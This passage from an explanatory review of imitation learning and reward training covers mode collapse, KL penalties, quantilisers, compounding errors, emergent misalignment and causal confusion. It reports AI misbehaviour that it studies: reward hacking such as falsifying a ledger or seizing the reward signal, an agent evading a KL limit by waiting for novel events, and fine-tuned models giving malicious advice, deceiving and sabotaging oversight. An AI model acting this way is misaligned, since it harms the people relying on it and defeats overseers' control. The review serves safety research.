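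To test the second case, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarded it for either answer. Across several penalty strengths, the model ended up giving a single answer in all but one of the ordinary runs, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. The optimum would have kept the original ratio, so unless that ratio was already extreme, the optimum alone doesn't explain the result. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2026), Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the reverse KL divergence, which leads training to concentrate on some of the likely regions of its target and neglect others. Both accounts could be right, since a training method can have a narrow target and also miss part of it.

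To prevent collapse, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good but rare answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The change restores variety among the answers that the reward counts as good, including any that exploit a flaw in the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the objective. According to the paper, maximising average reward pushes towards collapse, and a KL penalty only counteracts this.

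Human taste adds to the pressure. Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct and checked which of each pair the raters found more helpful. The raters tended to favour the answer that a base model thought more likely, in other words the more typical text. If the reward contains such a preference with weight α, so that r(y) = true quality + α log p0(y), the optimum becomes

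p*(y) ∝ p0(y)^(1 + α/B) · exp(true quality / B)

Among answers of equal quality, this has the same effect as sampling the imitator at temperature B/(B + α). If α and B are equal, that temperature is 0.5. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model, but their scale depends on the ratings, so they can't simply be combined with a developer's B. This part of the collapse makes the model more conventional. Like low-temperature sampling, it can remove objections only a minority of people would raise, but it doesn't favour answers that no human would give.

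### Where the aim comes from

Losing variety doesn't give an imitator an aim, because the behaviours it drops have no systematic connection with results. A clerk who only ever sends reminders is no keener to be paid than one who varies their approach. Reward training does create this connection. The optimum p* has the same form as MacDermott and colleagues' prediction for a goal-seeker, with the reward as the utility, 1/B as the rationality parameter, and the imitator's habits in place of a uniform distribution over the options.

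The model's aim comes from the reward, so whether that aim is new depends on what the reward measures. Clerks want clients to pay, so a model rewarded for payment pursues a human aim more strongly. But the reward leaves out the clerks' other aims, such as honesty, which now depend only on the habits the model learned by imitation. B sets how much weight those habits get. If the developers instead reward the model whenever the ledger shows the invoice as paid, it may learn to alter the ledger. That would be a new aim, because clerks who want the money have no use for a false entry.

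A reward can look sensible and still lead to this sort of result. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers that a model produces with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward mixes quality with a superficial feature and comes to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly but gives the highest score to the rare one, which is the worst. With these numbers, the formula for p* implies that average quality rises from 0.74 before training to 0.86 at B = 0.04, so a developer who stopped there would have good reason to think the reward was a good one. As B decreases further, average quality falls to 0.78 at B = 0.01 and to 0.40 at B = 0.001, where the model almost always gives the worst answer.

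Whether reward adds an aim may depend on how varied the training is and on the training rule. A model that has only ever written to one client may just have a habit of sending a particular letter. Testing it with a client who knows that no court has ruled could reveal this. Training on many clients who resist in different ways makes an aim more likely, because no fixed letter would earn the reward every time. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes a rule that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement. In its example, a system gets a reward of 10 for eating pizza and 100 for taking control of the reward itself, and under this rule it doesn't settle on taking control even after trying it. The example uses a small table of actions and doesn't establish that the rule would work for a language model.

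### A limit tied to the copy

The KL penalty is meant to keep a reward-trained model close to human behaviour, but it keeps the model close to an imitator of humans instead. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference can defeat the penalty's purpose.

In the false court order example, the clerks never make the claim, so a penalty based on the clerks would be infinite for any model that did, and no finite reward could offset it. The imitator makes the claim once in 100 letters, which is often enough for reward training to reinforce it. Closeness in KL divergence doesn't carry over from one pair to the next, so the trained model is infinitely far from the clerks even though the imitator is 0.01 nats from the clerks and the trained model is 4.56 nats from the imitator.

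Improving the imitator may not make such actions improbable enough to remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the person, gives shorter programs more initial weight, and updates the weights as data come in. For any program that predicts the person well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts that the person will do whatever maximises the reward. This is the switching imitator again, now as a hypothesis about the person. The two programs agree on all the data before the event, so the data don't change their relative weight. If the second program is Δ bits longer, its weight relative to the first is still 2^(−Δ) when the event happens.

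A reward-seeking agent can wait for such an event and then behave as the longer program predicts. Its total KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life, is then at most Δ bits. The theorem puts this at

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, U is the agent's utility function, and E is the new event. The term vξ combines the level of success the agent aims for with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The formula includes neither the humans' behaviour after the event nor the length of the agent's life. If Δ were 200 bits, the agent would need 139 nats in total. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00014 nats per action, which someone watching only the average wouldn't notice.

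More training data makes the simplest events familiar, so E has to become more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that their enormous datasets don't contain.

The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run, and it shows that a suitable reward-seeking policy exists, not that training would find it. A situation that is too new for human behaviour to be predicted may also be too new for the reward to be predicted, but rewards can often be predicted where behaviour can't. People can recognise a won chess game or a cured disease even when none of them would have taken the steps that led there.

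### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, a base language model. The model wrote the student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained from the same model wrote the teacher's side. After each reply from the student, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or fragments of words). The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation instead of a penalty.

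With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student gave empty replies. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for more of them. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. Staying silent after that used almost none, because a model gives a high probability to another empty turn after several in a row. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all its budget shifting towards silence and only partly reached it. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and chose the untrained model's teacher over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time.

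The silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the budget per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000 (corresponding to 10 nats) would respond to a student with repeated silence, so they conclude that the agent was further from people than from the imitator. They didn't measure this against human conversations. Mixtral's training data may also have contained blank worksheets and templates, in which case some of the silence accurately imitated the wrong kind of document. Either way, the experiment supports the part of the argument about redirection, because a reward-trained agent diverged from the imitator once to move it into a simple pattern, then needed little further divergence to stay there. They acknowledge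 that the experiment doesn't confirm another part, that the most rewarding behaviour is simple *because* it is the most rewarding. The agent also didn't have to overcome any obstacles, so its silence is weak evidence of an aim.

### Asking for help

Their proposed remedy is to replace the ordinary imitator with one that asks for help when plausible models of the person disagree, as in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. Suppose three models of the clerk remain plausible:

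| | Reminder | Instalments | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Model C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Cautious imitator | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.90, and with the remaining probability of 0.10 the imitator asks a clerk what to do. If one of the plausible models is correct, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the real clerk does. Any KL limit based on this imitator is then at least as strict as one based on the clerk, and it rules out any action the clerk would never take. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I *mightn't* do".

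The guarantee requires someone to be available to answer the system's requests, and if the models' predictions conflict about everything, the system can only make requests. Requests do become rarer, since the cubes of the probabilities of making one at each step add up to a finite number over infinite time. But a request probability of t^(−0.4) at step t, for example, would meet this condition and still lead to about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

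The guarantee also requires the true description of the person to be among the models considered, with enough initial weight to count as plausible. Nobody knows how to build a practical version of the method. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They add that any limit that keeps a system close to human behaviour will also limit how far it can surpass people.

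### Optimising only a little

Another response is to keep the reward but optimise it less. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces Jessica Taylor's proposal for this, the quantiliser. It is motivated by the concern that an agent told only to make money on the stock market would have no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantiliser ranks the actions in some base distribution, such as an imitator's, by expected reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities.

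No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If harm is never negative, this gives

expected harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

With q = 0.1, the probability of the false court order can rise from 1% to at most 10%. A KL limit allows a much larger increase, because it restricts an average over actions rather than each action separately. A limit of 2.3 nats, the highest divergence this quantiliser could reach, would let that probability reach 64%. A simple, practical method similar to the quantiliser is to draw n answers from the imitator and use the one with the highest reward. This makes no answer more than n times as likely as before.

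The bound is still relative to the imitator's behaviour, not the person's. If the imitator takes some disastrous action once in a million times and the person never does, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may take it once in 10,000 times. The quantiliser must also choose among whole plans. If it quantilises each step separately with q = 0.1, it can make a particular 20-step plan up to 10²⁰ times as likely, which removes much of the protection that comes from an imitator's errors being scattered.

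Limited optimisation can also fail early if the flaw in the reward is close to what the imitator already does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a small numerical model whose untrained answers have an average true reward of 0.31. With one flawed reward, a flexible optimiser first raised the true reward to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40 as optimisation continued. With another, a method that could move only a limited distance from the starting point lowered the true reward to 0.04 while raising the measured reward to 0.87.

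A small q also makes a quantiliser more capable but less safe. If the imitator would find a useful plan only once in a billion attempts, the quantiliser needs a q of about one in a billion to produce that plan reliably. Its bound then allows any harmful plan to become a billion times as likely.

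## Errors in unfamiliar situations

Recordings of human behaviour cover only the situations that people got into. Once an imitator acts for itself, its actions affect which situations it meets next, and some of these will be ones that no demonstrator met. Human drivers, for example, stay near the middle of their lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to steer with one wheel on the verge. An imitator that steers slightly wrong may end up on the verge, where it has few examples to imitate and is likely to steer worse. Distribution shift is the researchers' term for this difference between the situations in the training data and those in actual use.

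Theorists have worked out how fast errors can grow in this feedback loop, but whether the errors make the imitator pursue goals depends on what determines its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

### How fast errors accumulate

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved shortly before. Let ε be the imitator's error rate per step in the situations that the demonstrator visits, T the number of steps in the task, and suppose that each step can cost at most 1. Then

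extra cost ≤ ε × T²

Until its first error, the imitator is in the same situations as the demonstrator. If its chance of error in those situations is ε per step, the chance that it errs at all during a run of T steps is at most εT. After the first error, every remaining step might go wrong. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the imitator errs in at most 10% of runs, but each of those runs may contain as many as 100 errors, so the average can reach 10 errors per run. If one error did not make later ones more likely, the average would be 0.1.

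The total reaches the full 10 only if all the errors come at the first step. If they are spread evenly over the run, the maximum is about 5. Ross and colleagues cite an example that comes close to this maximum, in which each output depends on the one before. In effect, one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With the same error rate and length, their formula gives 4.7 mistakes per run.

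*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the imitator's inability to recover from mistakes. The extra cost would be at most uTε if the demonstrator could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most u, and if the imitator's error rate were ε even in the situations its own actions lead to. For a driver who needs three steps to get back into lane, this bound is 0.3.

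Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) to get a low error rate in those situations. The imitator acts, an expert records what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add these answers to the training data and train the imitator again. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. But it needs an expert throughout training, and most imitators, including language models, learn mainly from recordings.

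### Counting whole runs instead of steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that part of the problem came from how theorists had measured the training error. The older analysis counts wrong steps and, with n recorded runs, guarantees an error rate per step of roughly c/n, where c reflects how many imitators the training method can choose from. Behaviour cloning's logarithmic penalty adds up over a run, so lowering it fits the probabilities of whole runs. Foster and colleagues prove that the chance of *any* departure during a run is then roughly c/n.

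This chance is the same whether one follows the imitator or the demonstrator, because the two are in the same situations until they first disagree. The extra cost is therefore at most the chance of a departure multiplied by R, the largest possible total reward for a run. In full, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss of reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of possible imitators. To see the difference, take c = 1, ignore the constant factors and suppose that there are 1,000 recorded runs of 100 steps, with a reward of up to 1 per step. The older analysis allows an extra cost of 10, and the new one allows 0.1.

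Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. When they scaled the reward to the length of the task, longer tasks did not increase the loss, as the theory predicts. Length also made little difference in small experiments with generated text, though those results were less clear.

The guarantee holds only if the imitator uses the same internal settings at every step, as language models do, and the total reward has a fixed range. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with the length of the task, and so does the loss. The demonstrator must also always do the same thing in the same situation, which people don't do. When the demonstrator's behaviour varies and every step can earn a reward, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the task's length, and Foster and colleagues prove that in general no method can avoid this.

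Their main analysis also assumes that one of the possible imitators matches the demonstrator exactly. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop this assumption and ask how close an imitator gets to the best one available. For next-word prediction, the gap grows with the length of the text, and they prove that every training objective of this kind has the same weakness. A language model that cannot fully represent the people it copies may therefore accumulate errors, however many examples it learns from.

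### Actions on a continuous scale

An imitator can reproduce a word or a chess move exactly, but practically never a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this can make the accumulation of errors far worse. In their setting, the imitator learns only from recordings, without a description of how the system it controls will respond. If small disturbances can grow by themselves, as when someone balances a rod on a fingertip, then in some tasks no method can prevent errors from growing exponentially. A one-millimetre error that grew by 10% per step would reach almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

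An imitator's errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where disturbances die out. This holds for imitators that respond smoothly to their current situation, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. The proof uses two systems that the imitator cannot distinguish using the recordings it learns from. Each expert's corrections keep their own system steady but would destabilise the other one, so any correction the imitator copies will increase its errors in one of the two systems. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, doing nothing was worse than imitation at first but ended up better than every imitator they had trained.

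Robotics engineers had already adopted a helpful practice called action chunking, in which the imitator predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before it looks at the situation again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. During a chunk the imitator doesn't react to its own errors, which gives the system time to damp them.

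Chunking is not enough for unstable systems. For these, experts can add random noise to their own actions during recording, so that the data include small deviations and the corrections that follow. On a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as methods that consult the expert repeatedly.

### Drift without direction

These bounds don't describe what the imitator does once it has left the demonstrator's path. A car that wanders into a ditch and a car that heads for a different town can count as equally large errors.

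In the simplest case, the imitator drifts. It has no useful data for its situation, so its actions are more or less accidental, and they take it further from the situations it has data for and make its performance worse. Drift can look purposeful because an unstable system amplifies errors in particular directions. For example, a rod that starts to lean left always falls to the left, but gravity causes this consistency, and the rod would not go round an obstacle in its way.

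A language model, by contrast, has learned from so many kinds of text that almost any situation resembles something in its training data. For example, a letter that contains mistakes resembles other letters with mistakes, so the model can continue it fluently. Its errors in unfamiliar situations therefore depend heavily on how it interprets the situation.

### Mistakes as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error of this sort that would occur even with unlimited data. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model that learns from records of the expert's choices, without information about where the prize was, will correctly learn that the expert opens each box half of the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model chooses for itself,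 it opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is one half.

The expert knew where the prize was, so the expert's choice was evidence of its location. The model treats its own choice as if an expert had made it, even though that choice is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

Another simulation used a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knew which arm was best and pulled it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator that didn't know which arm was best played three runs of 20 rounds each and settled on the wrong arm in two of the runs.

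A calculation shows why the imitator kept pulling the same arm after losing. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by three. But an expert pulls an arm six times as often when it is the best, so if the imitator counts its own pull as an expert's, it multiplies those odds by six. Overall, a losing pull doubles the odds in favour of arm 3.

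The remedy is for the imitator to treat only the results of its actions as evidence, not the fact that it chose them. With this change, the imitator found the best arm in all three runs. However, Ortega and colleagues show that an imitator cannot in general learn to do this from recordings alone. During training, an expert who knows the hidden facts must say what they would have done after the imitator's own actions. The problem matters less when the situation reveals the hidden facts, for instance if a frog is croaking in one of the boxes.

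In text, the hidden fact may be who is writing. Suppose one in a hundred letter writers is a swindler, and a certain false sentence appears in half of the swindlers' letters and in one in a thousand of the honest ones. A letter with this sentence has an 83% chance of being a swindler's. An exact imitator would use that fact correctly. But if random noise makes an inexact imitator write the sentence in a letter that began honestly, it will predict the rest of the letter as if a swindler were probably writing. A single scattered error can thus become a lasting change of behaviour, like the switching imitator's.

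### Measurements on long tasks

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how language models respond to their own mistakes. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one of the words, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best Qwen3 or Gemma 3 model in this test, which had 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

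The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To tell which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect when the earlier answers were correct but still got worse when some were wrong. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from predicting the most likely continuation of a text, which larger models do better.

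Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reward training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Or they may have ignored the earlier answers, since their written reasoning did not refer to them. Removing the history helped the other models too, which fits the second explanation. Telling those models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

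These were all post-trained models from 2025 or earlier. Adding numbers is very different from most tasks, but Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on more realistic tests, such as shopping on a simulated website. They describe the models in the addition task as drifting towards "a personality that makes errors". Such a personality is consistent in a sense, but wrong sums don't bring about any outcome, so this is worse performance rather than goal-directed behaviour. Self-conditioning can only lead to a goal if the mistake is typical of someone who has one, as the false sentence was typical of a swindler.

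### Narrow examples and a broad change of character

Developers can also cause a model to infer wrongly who it is imitating, by fine-tuning it on examples that fit an unwanted character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an example. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a reply that contained deliberate security flaws. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

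Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects. Control models trained on good advice in each subject did not become misaligned. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it doesn't depend on removing safety training.

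Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured how often four open models gave misaligned answers. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and trained controls on harmless answers from the same field. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had another model judge whether the answers were misaligned.

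| | Medical | Legal | Security | Highest rate among controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0% |

A rate of 0.4% is one answer in 240. Between 4% and 18% of the harmfully trained models' answers were incoherent, and these do not count as misaligned. In a similar test, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers for the larger Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%.

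This fine-tuning is behaviour cloning. The demonstrator is usually another language model with instructions to write bad answers, and the imitator picks up behaviour that the examples don't contain. One explanation is that the examples are evidence about who wrote them. Suppose a careless adviser gives a harmful answer to one question in five, a malicious adviser does so for nine in ten, and there are a thousand careless advisers for every malicious one. After six harmful answers in a row, the adviser is about eight times as likely to be malicious as careless. A malicious adviser on medicine would probably also be malicious about money, so the inference carries over to other subjects.

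### Evidence for a persona

Some evidence from inside the models supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features, to look for features that had become more active after fine-tuning. The one with the strongest effect was a feature they call "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. When they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad advice, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or a similar character.

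Vetter and colleagues found comparable features in all four of their models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, almost twice the highest rate from fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from the same pool had almost no effect in the three smaller models. Most of the features that caused misalignment were about seeking power and control, as one would expect if a character with aims were involved.

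They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Wang and colleagues also found only a limited effect from human-written data, which appeared when the fine-tuned models had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. So the format of the examples, or something about how language models write, seems to matter as well as the content. This significantly limits how far the results apply to an imitator of people, since the clearest cases come from imitating text written by language models.

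### Doubts about the persona

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat a model as a person, and looks instead at how similarly the model processed the training examples and other prompts before fine-tuning. Results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) give this some support. The misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, and the model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. On this view, training on harmful answers changes the answers to whatever questions the model processes in a similar way, and explaining this doesn't require a character with an outlook of its own.

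Another possibility is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, so that the assistant's answers get mixed up with other characters' answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to separate this from a simple shift towards a harmful character. The experimenter would carry out the harmful fine-tuning while also training the model to answer personality questions as before when it plays other characters. If the assistant still became harmful, this damage could not be the whole cause.

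In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how consistent the misaligned persona is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each model whether a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one fitted it better. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, chose the aligned description every time, even though they also gave harmful answers.

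The models did not give harmful answers consistently. When Weckauff and colleagues counted a question as failed if any of ten attempts was harmful, every model failed more questions than it did in a single attempt. Models of both kinds sometimes gave harmless answers to the same questions. A person set on doing harm might also vary their answers, for example to avoid notice, but nothing in these results suggests that the models varied theirs for such a reason.

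The change is also easy to undo, which is another reason to doubt that it runs deep. Wang and colleagues completely suppressed the misalignment that came from training on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A system in an unfamiliar situation may lose its skills, as a drifting imitator does, or it may keep them and use them to pursue a goal that its developers did not intend. Researchers call the second error goal misgeneralisation. It can happen when two goals require the same behaviour throughout training, because the training data then do not determine which goal the system learns. In the standard demonstration, a system learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the system still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past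 the coin to the right-hand end.

The system had learned by reinforcement learning, as in most of the well-known demonstrations. Reward gives training a reason to build the skills needed to reach some outcome, and the only uncertainty is which outcome. Behaviour cloning can leave the same uncertainty. If the clerk in the records always closes a client's file on payment, the records fit a clerk who wants the money and a clerk who wants a tidy set of closed files. These two would behave differently towards a client who offers a plausible excuse for closing the file unpaid. But cloning would be equally satisfied with an imitator that had learned a collection of habits and neither goal, so it gives less reason to expect competent pursuit. (Misleading cues in the data can also produce a habit that looks like a goal.)

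Clear cases from pure imitation are harder to find. The gambling imitator of Ortega and colleagues comes close, because it pulls the wrong arm exactly as an expert would if that arm were the best. However, its error is about which arm is best, not about what is worth having. If someone removed that arm, the imitator would try others and eventually settle on one just as firmly.

Emergent misalignment is a better candidate for an error that introduces goal-directed behaviour. The affected models keep their general abilities, and their behaviour changes in the same broad direction on subjects far from the training data. If this happens because the model has adopted a character, that character could give it an aim. The aim would be new compared with the harmless assistant the developers started with, but not new to humanity, since the model would have learned it from villains in human writing.

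The experiments are good evidence that narrow imitation can broadly change what a model says, but weak evidence that the model has a consistent aim. A model that answers a question about ruling the world with a plan for domination has written the kind of text a villain would write, and the tests mostly stop there. They don't give the model a chance to pursue domination over many steps, or put an obstacle in its way.

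Wang and colleagues report more deception and sabotage of oversight in models that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks. But reward training produced that behaviour, and those models did not become broadly misaligned. To test whether imitation alone can produce such behaviour, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on narrow, harmful examples written by people and another on harmless examples as a control. They could then give both models long tasks with obstacles, on subjects unrelated to the training examples. If only the model trained on harmful examples kept pursuing the same unrequested outcome across those tasks, its wrong inference about whom to imitate would have given it a goal.

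## Shortcuts that follow surface cues

Some of an imitator's failures in unfamiliar situations come from shortcuts, which are rules based on a cue that played no part in people's reasons for acting. A shortcut can match what people did in nearly every recorded situation, but it goes wrong when the cue and the reason no longer occur together.

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives a precise version of the idea. Let u be the feature of the situation that people act on, and v a cue that tends to accompany it. An imitator without shortcuts satisfies

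P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

so that, given u, the cue makes no difference to the probability of any action a. Training tends to produce a shortcut when v is easier to learn than u, even if u predicts people's actions better.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, which show the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. For one network, the dashboard is masked. Both networks fit the recordings well. On the road, the network with the masked dashboard drives well, while the other brakes only when the light is on.

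Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second, and the driver brakes for five seconds when a pedestrian steps out. The brake light is off in the first of the 50 braking pictures, because the driver has not yet pressed the pedal. It is on in the other 49, and still on in the picture where the driver lets go. The rule "brake when the light is on" therefore gets two pictures wrong per stop, which makes it 99.8% accurate in a recording with one stop per 1,000 pictures. But one of those errors comes when the driver has to react to the pedestrian. On the road, the light comes on only after the imitator presses the pedal, so an imitator that waits for the light never brakes.

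The extra information did harm because it gave the network an easy way to lower its training penalty. Once the network can use the light to get 49 out of 50 braking pictures right, little penalty remains to push it towards recognising pedestrians, who vary in shape and size. Testing on recordings kept back from training doesn't reveal the problem, because a human driver controls the light in those too.

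The driving example is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in experiments. They gave imitator networks the previous action in two simple control tasks and three Atari games, where it appeared as a number on the screen. Other networks learned from the same demonstrations without seeing the previous action. The networks that saw it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted unseen demonstrations better than the other networks but played worse.

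They also cite an earlier experiment by other researchers, set in the realistic streets of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. An imitator that was given the car's recent path scored better on held-out driving than one that wasn't (0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When the two controlled the car, the imitator with the path history covered little more than half the distance, had 6.5 collisions on average instead of 3.4, and needed human intervention more than twice as often.

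### Repair by intervention

If the brake light is on, the driver is almost certainly braking. If a mechanic switches the light on, the driver will probably carry on as before. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the difference as

P(brake | do(light on)) ≪ 1, although P(brake | light on) ≈ 1

where "do" means that someone sets the light from outside. Recordings supply only the ordinary probability. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light, and setting the light by hand breaks its link with the hazard.

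De Haan and colleagues turned this into a method by putting a switch on each input variable and flipping the switches at random during training, so that one network learned to act on any subset of the variables. They then looked for the best setting of the switches, either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the network's actions differed most between settings, or by letting the network act under different settings and comparing the total rewards. With 30 variables there are about a billion settings, so they assumed that each variable contributed separately to the result.

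Comparing rewards worked within tens of trial runs on the two control tasks. In Pong and another game, it made the imitator perform as well as one that had never seen the number. In Pong, it kept variables that represented the ball and paddles and discarded the number. Asking the expert helped in the control tasks but not in the Atari games. The method works best when each variable stands for one thing. Results got worse when de Haan and colleagues scrambled together the three variables in one task.

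Shortcuts remain common in current robots. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement appeared more often with a particular background colour, and the robot learned to rely on the colour. Using one repair method, the researchers traced the robot's failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulling against a white background. After they rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

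Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) finds that how readily these models learn visual shortcuts depends greatly on the vision-language model they start from. The shortcuts enter in the early layers, and the later layers use the instruction to correct them, to varying degrees. Training against the visual cues often removed the shortcut entirely. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method and reports 69.1% average success on a test with altered visual conditions, 11.4 points above the best alternative.

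### Repeating the last action

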